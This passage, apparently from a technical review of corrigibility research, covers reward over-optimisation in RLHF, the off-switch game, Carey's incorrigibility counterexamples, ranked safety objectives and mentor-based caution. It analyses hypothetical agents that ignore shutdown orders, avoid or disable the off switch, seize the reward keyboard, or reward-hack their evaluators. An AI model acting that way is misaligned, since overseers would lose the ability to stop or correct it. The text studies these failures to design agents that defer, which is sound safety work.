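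This posterior omits uncertainty about the features. If the frozen layers produce the same features for lava and dirt, every sampled $w$ gives them the same reward, and the agent cannot represent uncertainty about lava separately from dirt. In the inverse-reward-design example, lava had its own feature, so its weight could stay uncertain.

### Ensembles of reward models

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If training continues too long, the scores can keep rising while the answers get worse by a more accurate measure. Researchers call this over-optimisation. To measure it, Gao and co-authors (2023) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement.

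An ensemble of reward models can serve as a rough posterior. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes two ways Coste and co-authors used one in 2023. One takes the lowest score from any model, and the other subtracts a variance penalty from the average score. Suppose three models score one answer 6, 6 and 5 and another 9, 8 and 2. The second answer has the higher average, but the first scores higher under the lowest-score rule (5 against 2) and with a penalty of half the variance (5.6 against 1.6). The 2025 paper also mentions estimating uncertainty from a single reward model's last layer, which takes less computation.

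Neither rule helps when all three models overrate an answer. If they all learned to give long answers high scores and they score a long, useless one 9, the lowest score is 9 and the variance is zero.

Partly shared errors also limit the benefit of using several reward models. Suppose a language model writes 100 equally good answers and picks the one with the highest score. If a single reward model has the same errors as in the earlier example of 100 unseen actions, it overrates the chosen answer by about 2.5 on average. Averaging five models with independent errors reduces this to 1.1. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces it only to 1.9, and adding more models cannot bring it below about 1.8.

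This is consistent with the experiments summarised in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), where ensembles held up better under optimisation if their members were pretrained separately than if they shared a pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning. But even separately pretrained ensembles didn't eliminate reward hacking, because all the members shared some failures. The 2025 paper on behaviour-supported regularization reaches the same conclusion for ensembles that have no additional information about unfamiliar answers.

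New comparisons can supply some of that information. In iterated RLHF, developers repeatedly collect comparisons of the current model's answers and retrain the reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested this with a simulated gold standard and found that over-optimisation shrank with each round. The improvement began to level off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained. Restarting each round from the original language model was the most robust approach, but it left less room for optimisation.

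Developers could also use an ensemble's disagreement to choose which comparisons to collect. In 2022, however, Gleave and Irving trained reward models on different random samples of the data and found that choosing comparisons by the ensemble's uncertainty worked no better than choosing them at random. An assistant that used such an ensemble to decide what to ask could have the same problem.

### Inferring a goal and deciding what to do about it

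Even an agent with an accurate belief can fail to ask a useful question. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant, CLIPS, that shows why. CLIPS assumes that the principal plans for both herself and the assistant, carries out her own part and mentions some of the assistant's. If she puts three plates on a table and asks for forks and knives, CLIPS can infer that she wants three of each.

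For each possible goal, CLIPS searches for good joint plans. A noisily rational model gives the probability of the principal's actions under each plan, and a language model estimates the probability of her words. CLIPS combines the two with Bayes' rule to get a posterior over goals. It excludes its own actions from the evidence because an assistant that had stood still so far might otherwise infer that the principal wants something she needs no help with.

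Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles in which the principal wants one of four gems, some of them behind locked doors. The table gives the average probability assigned to the true goal, the share of chosen actions that were correct (precision), the share of correct actions that were chosen (recall), and the length of the resulting plans relative to those of CLIPS.

| Method | True goal | Precision | Recall | Plan length |
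|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.26 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 1.68 |
| GPT-4V, a 2023 model | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 | – |
| Average of 100 people | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 | – |

CLIPS could list every goal because there were only four gems. Its inference was therefore exact for its model of the principal, apart from errors in the estimated costs of plans. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that larger problems would need sampling. The 0.74 is below 1 partly because some puzzles don't contain enough evidence to identify the goal.

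The second approximation is QMDP, which CLIPS uses to choose actions. QMDP averages an action's value over the possible goals as if the assistant were about to learn the true one. This works well when one action suits several goals. In one puzzle, the principal asks CLIPS to unlock a red door, and it picks the door that leads to both gems she might want. But QMDP leaves out the benefit of learning about the goal by asking a question.

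Suppose the blue and green doors are six steps away in opposite directions, and the assistant correctly gives a probability of 0.6 that the principal wants blue. The assistant can ask which door is right, which takes one step, or find out when it reaches a door. QMDP chooses actions as if the assistant will know the answer after its next step. Under that assumption, walking towards blue takes a total of 6 steps if blue is right and 8 if green is, for an average of 6.8. Asking takes 7, the same as standing still for a step, so the assistant walks towards blue. The same comparison favours walking at every later step. If the principal wants green, the trip actually takes 18 steps, so the real average is 10.8, compared with 7 for asking first.

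To recover these 3.8 steps, the assistant would need to plan over its future beliefs. A more accurate posterior would not help, because the belief of 0.6 was already right. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend such planning for assistants that ask questions, but their experiments could not measure this kind of loss because CLIPS could not ask questions and its belief stayed fixed once it began to help.

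Better planning would not be enough if the inference were wrong. An assistant that plans perfectly but gives blue a probability of 0.95 expects to walk 6.6 steps if it goes straight to the blue door. This is less than 7, so it doesn't ask either.

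## When does uncertainty about the objective make an agent defer?

A principal's decision to leave an agent running or switch it off can give the agent information it lacks, just as her answer to a question would, because the decision depends on whether she wants what the agent is about to do. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when this gives the agent a reason to defer, that is, to leave her free to stop it.

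### The off-switch game

The agent is considering an action whose value to the principal is $U$. She knows $U$, while the agent has only a belief about it. The agent can do one of three things:

- act at once, bypassing the off switch, for a value of $U$
- switch itself off, for a value of 0
- propose the action and let her either allow it or switch the agent off

A rational principal allows the action if $U$ is at least 0 and otherwise presses the switch. Deferring therefore yields whichever is larger, $U$ or 0. An agent that doesn't consult her must choose between acting and stopping without knowing $U$. Its incentive to defer is the difference in expected value:

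$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

The agent's expected gain from deferring is never negative. If acting looks better than stopping, the agent gains the losses the principal would prevent, $\mathbb{E}[\max(-U,0)]$. If stopping looks better, it gains the benefits she would allow, $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$. Both are positive as long as the agent gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. This gain is another case of the value of information, with the principal's decision as the observation.

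Suppose an action is worth +1 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. On average, acting is worth $0.8 - 2 = -1.2$, stopping is worth 0, and deferring is worth 0.8, because the human allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad. The agent should defer as long as asking reduces the reward by less than 0.8.

The incentive to defer disappears if the principal's choice is unrelated to $U$. If she tossed a coin to decide whether to press the switch, deferring would be worth −0.6, less than stopping. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a switch to a lightning strike. The incentive also disappears if the agent is certain of $U$, since her choice then gives it no new information about $U$. In that case, deferring does no harm if she is rational, but it does if she might make a mistake.

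*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley that seems to conflict with deference in the off-switch game. According to the theorem, an agent that prefers the prospect of staying on to the prospect of shutting down will reliably act to prevent shutdown, and an agent with the opposite preference will cause shutdown. The off-switch game can have a different outcome because staying on is worth more with the principal's permission than without it (1 versus −1.2 in the example).

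### Losing the bad hypothesis

Suppose the agent's approximate posterior gives the bad outcome a probability of $q$ instead of 0.2. The agent then values acting at $1 - 11q$ and deferring at $1 - q - c$, where $c$ is the cost of asking. It prefers to defer only if $10q$ is greater than $c$.

If the approximation no longer includes the bad hypothesis, $q$ is 0. The agent then values acting at 1 and deferring at $1-c$, so it acts if there is any penalty for asking, even though the true expected value of acting is still −1.2.

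An inaccurate probability is much less harmful than a missing hypothesis. If the penalty for asking is 0.1, the agent will still ask when $q$ is just above 0.01, about a twentieth of the correct value.

An approximation built from five independent samples of the exact posterior would miss the bad hypothesis with probability $0.8^5$, or 0.33. With twenty samples, the probability is 0.01. If just one of the twenty samples is the bad hypothesis, $q$ is 0.05, and the agent asks whenever the penalty for asking is below 0.5. A real ensemble may be more likely to miss the bad hypothesis, because its members are not independent samples.

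If the agent uses a Gaussian approximation, whether it defers depends on how the designer fits the Gaussian. With the same mean and variance as the exact belief, the agent would value deferring at 1.22, which is too high, but it would still defer. A narrow Gaussian centred on +1 would give the bad outcome almost no probability, so the agent would act without deferring.

The width of the approximate belief affects whether an agent defers, even when the exact belief is Gaussian. An agent that expects an action to be worth 1, with a standard deviation of 1, expects to gain 0.083 by deferring to a rational principal. If its approximation halves the standard deviation, it expects to gain only 0.004. If each question reduces the payoff by 0.01, the agent asks when it uses the exact belief but acts without asking when it uses the approximation.

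Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct. In their simulations, the principal got the most value when the agent's uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Extra uncertainty made the agent more willing to defer but reduced that value, and the loss grew with the number of actions the agent had to choose from.

### Principals who make mistakes

If the principal makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, deferring in the example is worth

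$$0.8(1-e) - 0.2 \times 10e = 0.8 - 2.8e$$

This is positive if $e$ is below about 0.29. Above that, the agent should switch itself off. With the correct posterior, it should never act without her, however unreliable she is. An agent that underestimates the bad outcome may act without her, as the table shows for free questions.

| Agent's probability of the bad outcome | Value of acting | Deferring, no mistakes | Deferring, mistakes 10% of the time |
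|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (correct) | −1.20 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

At 0.01, the agent would defer to a perfect principal, but it overrides one who is wrong one time in ten. The principal's mistakes and the agent's overconfidence both weaken the incentive to defer, and together they can remove it even when neither would alone.

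How often a real principal makes mistakes may depend on the stakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a noisily rational principal, who allows the action with probability $\pi(U) = 1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, where a larger $\beta$ means more mistakes. With $\beta = 1$, she would block the good action 27 per cent of the time but allow the bad one less than once in 20,000 decisions. Deferring to her would then be worth 0.58, compared with 0.05 if she made both mistakes 27 per cent of the time.

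For a Gaussian belief with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, they derive

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(\text{correction})$$

A correction is a decision by the principal that overrides the agent's best guess. The last term is what the agent would lose if these corrections were random. The term before it is what the agent gains because the principal's decisions are related to $U$. This gain is large when the agent is uncertain and the principal's probability of allowing the action rises steeply with its value, as measured by the slope $\pi'$. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool as a case where deference is a bad idea. The car knows what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of whether it is doing it, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

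Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumptions of a Gaussian belief and this particular pattern of mistakes. They show that five numbers are enough to decide. These are the probability $p$ that the action is good, its average value $g$ if it is good, the average loss $l$ if it is bad, and the probabilities $r_+$ and $r_-$ that the principal decides correctly in each case. Deferring is then worth

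$$p\,r_+\,g - (1-p)(1-r_-)\,l$$

A principal's overall accuracy can therefore be misleading. In the example, someone who approves everything is right 80 per cent of the time, but deferring to her is worth −1.2, the same as acting without her. Deferring to someone who is right 80 per cent of the time both when the action is good and when it is bad is worth 0.24.

### Learning the belief from comparisons

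The agent in these games starts with a belief, whereas in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) it learns one. The principal first sends the agent a set of comparisons, such as which of two amounts of butter makes a better risotto. The agent infers her utility function from these, then decides whether to try a new recipe, keep the old one or defer.

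The conclusions are similar to those of the original game. If the principal can make mistakes, deferring is optimal only if the agent is still uncertain after reading her message. If sending messages reduces the payoff, an agent without uncertainty never defers, even to a rational principal.

Benavoli and colleagues also tested whether the approximation has to be accurate. They simulated 1,000 principals, generated 30 noisy comparisons from each, and computed the agent's posterior in four ways. One method kept only the most probable utility function, much as an ordinary neural network would, and with it the agent never deferred. The agent's decisions differed little among the other three methods, which were two Gaussian approximations and a more accurate method based on sampling.

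This is encouraging for approximate posteriors, but the case is fairly easy. In the game, the agent knows the prior and how often the principal makes mistakes, and Benavoli and colleagues leave the effect of a wrong prior to future work. Both approximations are also Gaussian, so they give some probability to every possible value, whereas a small ensemble can leave some values out entirely.

### Orders the agent can refuse

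An agent that defers in the off-switch game has to accept the principal's decision. In 2017, Smitha Milli and co-authors studied a different arrangement, in which the principal gives an order and the agent decides whether to obey. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, reports their theorem that an agent with the correct posterior never lowers expected reward by disobeying the principal.

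For example, suppose the principal in the earlier case is wrong 30 per cent of the time and tells the agent to go ahead. The probability of the bad outcome falls from 0.20 to 0.10, but the action is still worth slightly less than 0, so the agent does better by staying off.

Freedom to ignore orders is dangerous if the agent's posterior is wrong. Suppose a human overseer who is wrong 10 per cent of the time orders the agent to stop. Her order raises the correct probability of the bad outcome to 0.69, so acting has an expected value of −6.6. An agent whose posterior gives the bad outcome no probability assumes the order is a mistake and acts, expecting a reward of 1.

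Carey uses a more extreme error to examine how shutdown can fail. An agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the principal knows which. One agent in ten has a sign error in its reward function and values the −50 outcome at +54. It prefers the risky action in both cases, so nothing the principal tells it about her objective can change its choice. There is a 5 per cent chance that the agent is faulty and the risky action is worth −50, which reduces the expected value by 2.5. No policy the principal follows can make up for this, since she can gain at most 2.

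The table shows the effect of adding different kinds of shutdown to this problem. "Compensation" means the agent receives as much reward for shutting down as it expected from carrying on. This is a version of an idea Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010.

| Design | Faulty agent told to shut down | Best expected value for the principal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent judges whether to obey | Carries on | Negative |
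| Built-in shutdown that overrides the agent | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| Built-in shutdown, but the agent can avoid the button | Avoids the button beforehand | Negative |
| Large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so do working agents | 0 |
| Compensation, where avoiding the button has a small cost | Shuts down | Positive |
| Compensation, where avoiding the button has a small benefit | Avoids the button beforehand | Negative |

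The 0.9 comes from ordering the safe action and then a shutdown. Working agents earn 1 by following the first order, while faulty ones ignore it but have to stop at the second. Carey suggests that avoiding the button could have a small benefit, for instance if the agent could reuse the shutdown mechanism's parts.

Milli and co-authors proposed a safeguard against wrong models. The agent obeys every order for a trial period, then checks how well its model predicted those orders. If the predictions were poor, it defers permanently. Carey's counterexample is an agent whose model treats a good action and a bad one as the same. This agent predicts the principal's orders perfectly, passes the check, and from then on always takes the bad action, so if the good action was shutting down, it never shuts down again.

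These examples show that uncertainty about the objective doesn't guarantee obedience when the model contains an error. They don't show how common such errors are, because Carey chose the 10 per cent rate and the size of the loss for illustration. As a remedy, Carey proposes a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a system with no incentive to remove it.

### More rounds and other sources of information

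The off-switch game also ends after one decision, so the agent gives up no later opportunities by shutting down. Suppose instead that there are ten rounds and two actions, A and B, each equally likely to be worth 1 or −1 per round. The agent proposes A, and the principal tells it to shut down. The agent now knows that A is bad but has learned nothing about B. There is an even chance that B would earn 1 in each of the nine remaining rounds, so staying on to propose it is worth 4.5 on average, and an agent that could refuse the order would do so.

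If the principal can also reply "not that one", the agent no longer has this incentive. She would say that if B were good, so an order to shut down implies that both actions are bad. But asking in every round takes up her time, and people judge long plans less reliably than single actions. An agent that takes these drawbacks into account will sometimes act without asking. Such failures of strict obedience can be fairly harmless. In the ten-round example, the agent ignores the shutdown order but doesn't carry out the action she rejected.

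More worryingly, the agent may be able to get the same information elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it might then disable its off switch, learn what it needs and decide for itself. If the principal in the original example is wrong 10 per cent of the time, deferring is worth 0.52. Disabling the switch and running a free, perfectly reliable test of the action would be worth 0.8. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the lack of other sources of information as a third condition for deference, along with calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational principal.

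The agent's incentive to defer also weakens as it learns. An agent that has correctly learned everything relevant has little need to ask. But if its model is wrong, it can become just as certain of the wrong objective and treat the principal's objections as mistakes.

Adding a second agent makes the incentives harder to predict. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025), two agents can ask for supervision. The agents don't know whether the best action for each depends on what the other does. Under some beliefs, one agent becomes more willing to ask as the principal becomes less rational, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the one-agent game.

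### When the principal cannot get through

Even an uncertain agent may be impossible to correct if it misreads the principal's actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot build a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, the person adds the third, and the robot adds the last. One possible shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top, added in either order.

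Suppose she wants both at the side, and the robot initially gives this shape a probability of $b$. A literal robot interprets her move as if she were building alone. She would then always put the third block at the side for the shape she wants, and half the time for the other shape. If she puts it there, Bayes' rule gives her shape a probability of

$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac12(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

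With $b = 0.2$, this is only 0.33, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. If she puts the third block on top instead, the robot puts the last one at the side, which also completes the wrong shape. Whenever $b$ is below one third, she has no way to get what she wants. The robot is uncertain and updates by Bayes' rule, but its likelihood leaves out the possibility that she is trying to communicate with it.

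A pragmatic robot assumes that she has considered how a literal robot would respond. If she wanted one block in each position, her best move would be to put hers on top, because the literal robot would then very likely put the last one at the side. If she put hers at the side, the literal robot would be less sure what to do. The pragmatic robot therefore takes a block at the side as a sign that she wants both there. If she is fully rational, it becomes certain of this after one move, for any $b$ above zero.

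Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning gives both players an optimal strategy if every goal has its own signalling action and signalling carries no penalty. But the reasoning relies on the principal noticing what may be a very small advantage of one move over another. They also argue that a pragmatic robot is more responsive to people even if its model of them is inaccurate, but they tested the method only by calculating beliefs in the block example, without human participants.

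### Ranking deference above the task

A designer can also make deference independent of what the agent believes about its objective. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as part of an assistance game, but with the command acting as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task. Nayebi (2026), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks several objectives so that the task always comes last. The agent maximises $\alpha_1U_1 + \dots + \alpha_5U_5$, where the weights $\alpha_i$ decrease down this list:

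1. Wait for approval, which scores +1, while acting or switching itself off scores −1.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid changes that remove future options.
5. Do the task, whose value lies between $-B$ and $B$.

The weights have to be far enough apart. One of the conditions is

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5$$

Waiting instead of acting adds $2\alpha_1$ to the total. Under the condition, this is more than the agent could gain from truthfulness, low impact and the task combined. The agent therefore waits whatever it believes about the task, even if its posterior no longer includes the bad hypothesis.

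Nayebi proves that in a one-round game, every optimal policy waits whenever it can, leaves the switch working and tells the truth. This holds no matter how information is divided between the agent and the principal. Nayebi contrasts this result with a 2025 one by Garber and co-authors, who found that giving the principal more information can make an ordinary assistance agent less willing to wait.

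Waiting doesn't ensure a good outcome. In the earlier example, deferring to a principal who is wrong 40 per cent of the time is worth −0.32, but the ranked agent still waits, even though switching itself off would be worth 0. To prove that the principal benefits on average, Nayebi assumes that she always stops the agent when her information makes the action look worse than shutdown, and that shutdown has an expected value of at least 0. The agent also asks when it has nothing to learn, because its first objective rewards waiting rather than information. A household robot, for example, might ask before picking up each cup.

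The one-round guarantee tolerates some error. If the agent has learned its objectives imperfectly or plans imperfectly, the probability of a violation is at most proportional to the size of those errors. Nayebi extends this to many rounds and to any new agents the system creates, provided they inherit the same objectives. But the theorem requires every safety margin to be larger than

$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\big(\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5\big)$$

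One of the margins is at most $\alpha_4$, while the sum in brackets is more than four times $\alpha_4$. The requirement can therefore hold only if the discount factor $\gamma$ is below one ninth. Agents that plan ahead typically use 0.9 or more, so the proof doesn't cover them.

The guarantees also apply only while the objectives stay intact. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an agent altered by an attacker will ever break the rules, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

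Finally, under this ranking, the agent's deference doesn't depend on its beliefs about the task, but it still depends on its beliefs about the world, because the agent has to predict whether an action will disable the off switch. If its model assigns zero probability to that outcome, the second objective gives it no reason to avoid the action.

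## Can caution make up for a wrong posterior?

A designer who doubts an agent's posterior can leave it unchanged and make the agent act on it more cautiously. Some offline methods plan for the worst model that fits the data, and the robot that avoided lava planned for the worst sampled objective. A cautious rule can compensate when the posterior gives a possibility too little probability. It helps less when the hypotheses leave that possibility out, because the agent then needs some other reason to be careful, such as the presence of a person who has information it lacks.

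### Planning for the worst few per cent

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, have the agent maximise the average of its worst returns instead of the average of all of them. This quantity is the conditional value at risk (CVaR). For a return $G$ and a level $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \text{VaR}_u(G)\,du$$

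where $\text{VaR}_u(G)$ is the smallest value that $G$ stays at or below with probability at least $u$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, CVaR is the average of the worst 5 per cent of outcomes. With $\alpha = 1$ it is the ordinary expected return.

In the off-switch example, acting is worth +1 or −10, stopping is worth 0, and the correct probability of the bad outcome is 0.20. If the agent's approximate posterior gives that outcome a probability $q$ no greater than $\alpha$, acting has a CVaR of $1 - 11q/\alpha$.

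| Agent's probability of the bad outcome | Expected value of acting | CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ | CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (correct) | −1.20 | −10.00 | −10.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | −1.75 | −10.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.45 | −1.20 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An agent that maximises expected value prefers acting to stopping when $q$ is below 0.09. At $\alpha = 0.05$, $q$ has to be below 0.0045, so the agent can underestimate the danger by a factor of about 40 and still stop. But if the posterior gives the bad outcome zero probability, the agent acts at every level of $\alpha$.

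Rigter and colleagues prove a result that explains the last row. CVaR equals the expected return against an imaginary adversary that can increase the probability of bad models in the prior and of unlucky events within each model. Together, these changes can multiply the probability of any course of events by at most $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the adversary can raise a probability of 0.01 to 0.20, which happens to be the correct value here, but it can't raise a probability of zero.

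Their planner adds this adversary to BAMCP's search tree, where it takes its turn after the agent acts and before the result is determined. To limit the adversary's moves, the planner has to compute the posterior at every node in the tree instead of only at the root, which rules out complicated priors.

Rigter and colleagues tested the planner on a betting game. The agent starts with 10 units of money and can bet up to 10 units in each of six rounds. It doesn't know its chance of winning, but the average chance under the prior is 10/11. The table shows the agent's final money over 2,000 games.

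| Planner | Worst 3% | Worst 20% | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse, $\alpha = 0.03$ | 9.98 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Risk-averse, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 0.00 | 20.09 | 46.84 |
| BAMCP | 0.00 | 17.07 | 59.36 |

The most cautious agent hardly ever bets, because its first bet would lose in about 9 per cent of games, so the worst 3 per cent of games would all start with a loss. In a driving task, the same level of caution raised the average return in the worst 3 per cent of trips from 5.6 to 23.5 but lowered the overall average from 50.2 to 29.6.

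Caution also requires an accurate model of how outcomes are correlated. Another planner in the test used $\alpha = 0.03$ but replaced the prior with its average, as planning in the mean MDP does. It lost everything in its worst 3 per cent of games. The planner treated the chance of winning as a known 10/11, which gives three losses in a row a probability of 0.0008. Under the prior, the probability is 0.035, because each loss makes it more likely that the game is a bad one.

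All these games drew the chance of winning from the agent's own prior, so the results don't show how the planner does when the prior is wrong.

### Letting a mentor act

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes two environments. In the first, action A earns a reward of 1 per step, while taking action B even once means earning 0 forever. In the second, the actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in needs outside information to be sure of doing well, because trying either action could leave it earning 0 forever.

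In the off-switch game this came from a principal who judged a proposed action. But people may fail to notice that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if they would never carry out that sequence themselves. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, therefore have a mentor choose the action. At each step their agent does the following:

1. Keep the most probable world models until together they cover more than a fraction $\beta$ of the posterior.
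2. Find the policy with the highest worst-case value among these models.
3. Draw one world model and one model of the mentor from the posterior, and calculate how well that mentor would do in that world.
4. Hand the decision to the mentor if this value exceeds the worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if the worst-case value is 0. Otherwise, follow the policy from step 2.

Their main safety result is about events that have never happened before. Let $E$ be such an event, and let $\mu$ be the true environment. Now imagine a twin environment $\mu_E$ that is identical until $E$ happens and gives no reward afterwards. Nothing the agent observes before $E$ can tell the two apart, so Bayes' rule never changes the odds between them. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the twin is among the models the agent keeps, and causing $E$ has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then does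 something else or hands over to the mentor. With $w(\mu_E)$ as the twin's prior probability,

$$P(\text{the agent is the first to cause } E) \;\le\; \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

The designers don't have to think of $E$, but their set of hypotheses must contain the true environment and its twins. One such set contains every environment that a program can simulate within certain limits on time and memory. An ensemble of five or a hundred learned models has no such twins, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The bound also requires a lot of pessimism. If the twin has a prior probability of one in a million, keeping the risk below 1 per cent requires a $\beta$ of at least 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the agent is intractable except with very simple sets of models.

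Cohen and Hutter also apply the idea, in an informal argument, to an agent that is unsure what its reward measures. Suppose an operator types in the agent's reward. The reward could be whatever number someone enters at the keyboard, or it could be the operator's satisfaction, and both hypotheses fit the past equally well. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out which is right. A pessimistic agent that keeps both hypotheses judges this plan by the operator's satisfaction, which would be low.

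Kosoy assumes more about the mentor and proves a stronger result about performance. The mentor must never make a fatal mistake and must take the best long-term action with probability above some $\varepsilon$ in every state. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses about both the environment and the mentor. It acts alone only if every remaining hypothesis gives the mentor some chance of taking the same action. Otherwise, it delegates to the mentor.

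The earlier example of an unknown arm that may break the machine shows how this helps. When the arm was equally likely to be good or bad, the Bayes-optimal agent never tried it. Suppose a mentor pulls the arm one time in ten if it is good and never if it is bad. If the mentor pulls it once, the agent knows that it is safe. If the mentor instead picks the known arm on 44 delegated pulls, the probability that the unknown arm is good falls below 1 per cent. Kosoy's algorithm discards hypotheses below a chosen threshold, so with a threshold of 1 per cent the agent would then give up on the arm. If the arm is good, the agent would make this mistake about once in a hundred cases, and it would never break the machine.

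*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes an agent that does not use a posterior. It asks for help in states unlike any it has seen and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar states. This assumes that knowledge transfers between similar states, and some such assumption seems necessary. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that without one, the agent might have to avoid every mistake, which is impossible even in fairly simple settings, and suggests Bayesian inference as a possible alternative.

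| Method | What the mentor must be like | What the agent must know | Performance in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter | Follows one of the policies the agent considers, and can be trusted not to cause the disaster | Hypotheses that include the true environment | At least as good as the mentor |
| Kosoy | Never makes a fatal mistake, and sometimes takes the best action | A finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth | Close to the best possible |
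| Plaut and colleagues | Can be suboptimal | How similar any two states are | Close to the mentor |

A related idea applies to agents that imitate people. A Bayesian imitator averages over its models of the demonstrator, so it gives some probability to actions that the demonstrator might never take. A pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. If one model puts the probabilities of two actions at 0.7 and 0.3 and another puts them at 0.4 and 0.6, the imitator takes the actions with probabilities 0.4 and 0.3 and asks for help the remaining 0.3 of the time. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proposes restraining a reward-maximising agent by penalising it for departing from such an imitator's behaviour. The paper sums up this rule as "Don't do anything I *might* never do". The drawback is that there may be no policy close to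 the imitator, because the imitator's action probabilities add up to less than 1.

### Hypotheses that leave gaps

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 for agents that cannot represent the real world in full. An ordinary hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set $\Phi$ of probability distributions, which allows it to describe some features of the world and make no claim about the rest. The agent plans for the worst member of the set:

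$$\max_\pi\, \min_{P \in \Phi}\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{P}[G]$$

Suppose the commuter believes that the chance of a bus is at least 0.35 in every step, but has no idea how it varies above that, for example with the weather or traffic. The worst member of her set has a chance of exactly 0.35 throughout, which makes waiting worth $0.35/0.415 \approx 0.843$. Walking is worth 0.81, so she waits.

The commuter's expected return is then at least 0.843 in any world where the minimum holds, even if the buses follow a pattern too complicated for her to imagine. An ordinary Bayesian commuter would need a hypothesis that predicts this pattern well to get a similar guarantee. The same approach can handle a principal whose mistakes are hard to model. In the off-switch example, deferring to someone who is right 80 per cent of the time about both good and bad actions was worth 0.24. If the principal is right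 at least that often about both, deferring to her is worth at least 0.24, whatever causes her mistakes.

The guarantee fails if the minimum is wrong. In a strike, the commuter would wait forever and earn nothing. An infra-Bayesian agent can hold several sets and learn which fit its experience, so she could protect herself by giving some prior probability to a second set that allows for strikes. She would then value a plan by averaging its worst cases across the sets, weighted by the prior.

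An agent that applies Bayes' rule separately to each probability distribution in a set, and then plans for the worst case again, might abandon a plan it judged best at the start. To prevent this, the infra-Bayesian update rule also records how likely the evidence was under each distribution and how much the plan would have earned if events had gone differently.

### Waiting to learn the objective

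An agent can also have a reason to be careful because it expects to learn its objective later. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study an assistance game in which the principal reveals the true reward function at some random time and gives no information about it before then. They call it a delayed-specification game. If she has the same probability $p$ of revealing it at every step, the agent should behave until then as if its reward in state $s$ were

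$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_R[R(s)] + p\,\mathbb{E}_R[V^*_R(s)]$$

with a discount factor of $(1-p)\gamma$. Both averages are over the reward functions the agent considers possible. The first term is the average reward now, and the second is how well the agent could do from this state once it knows what she wants.

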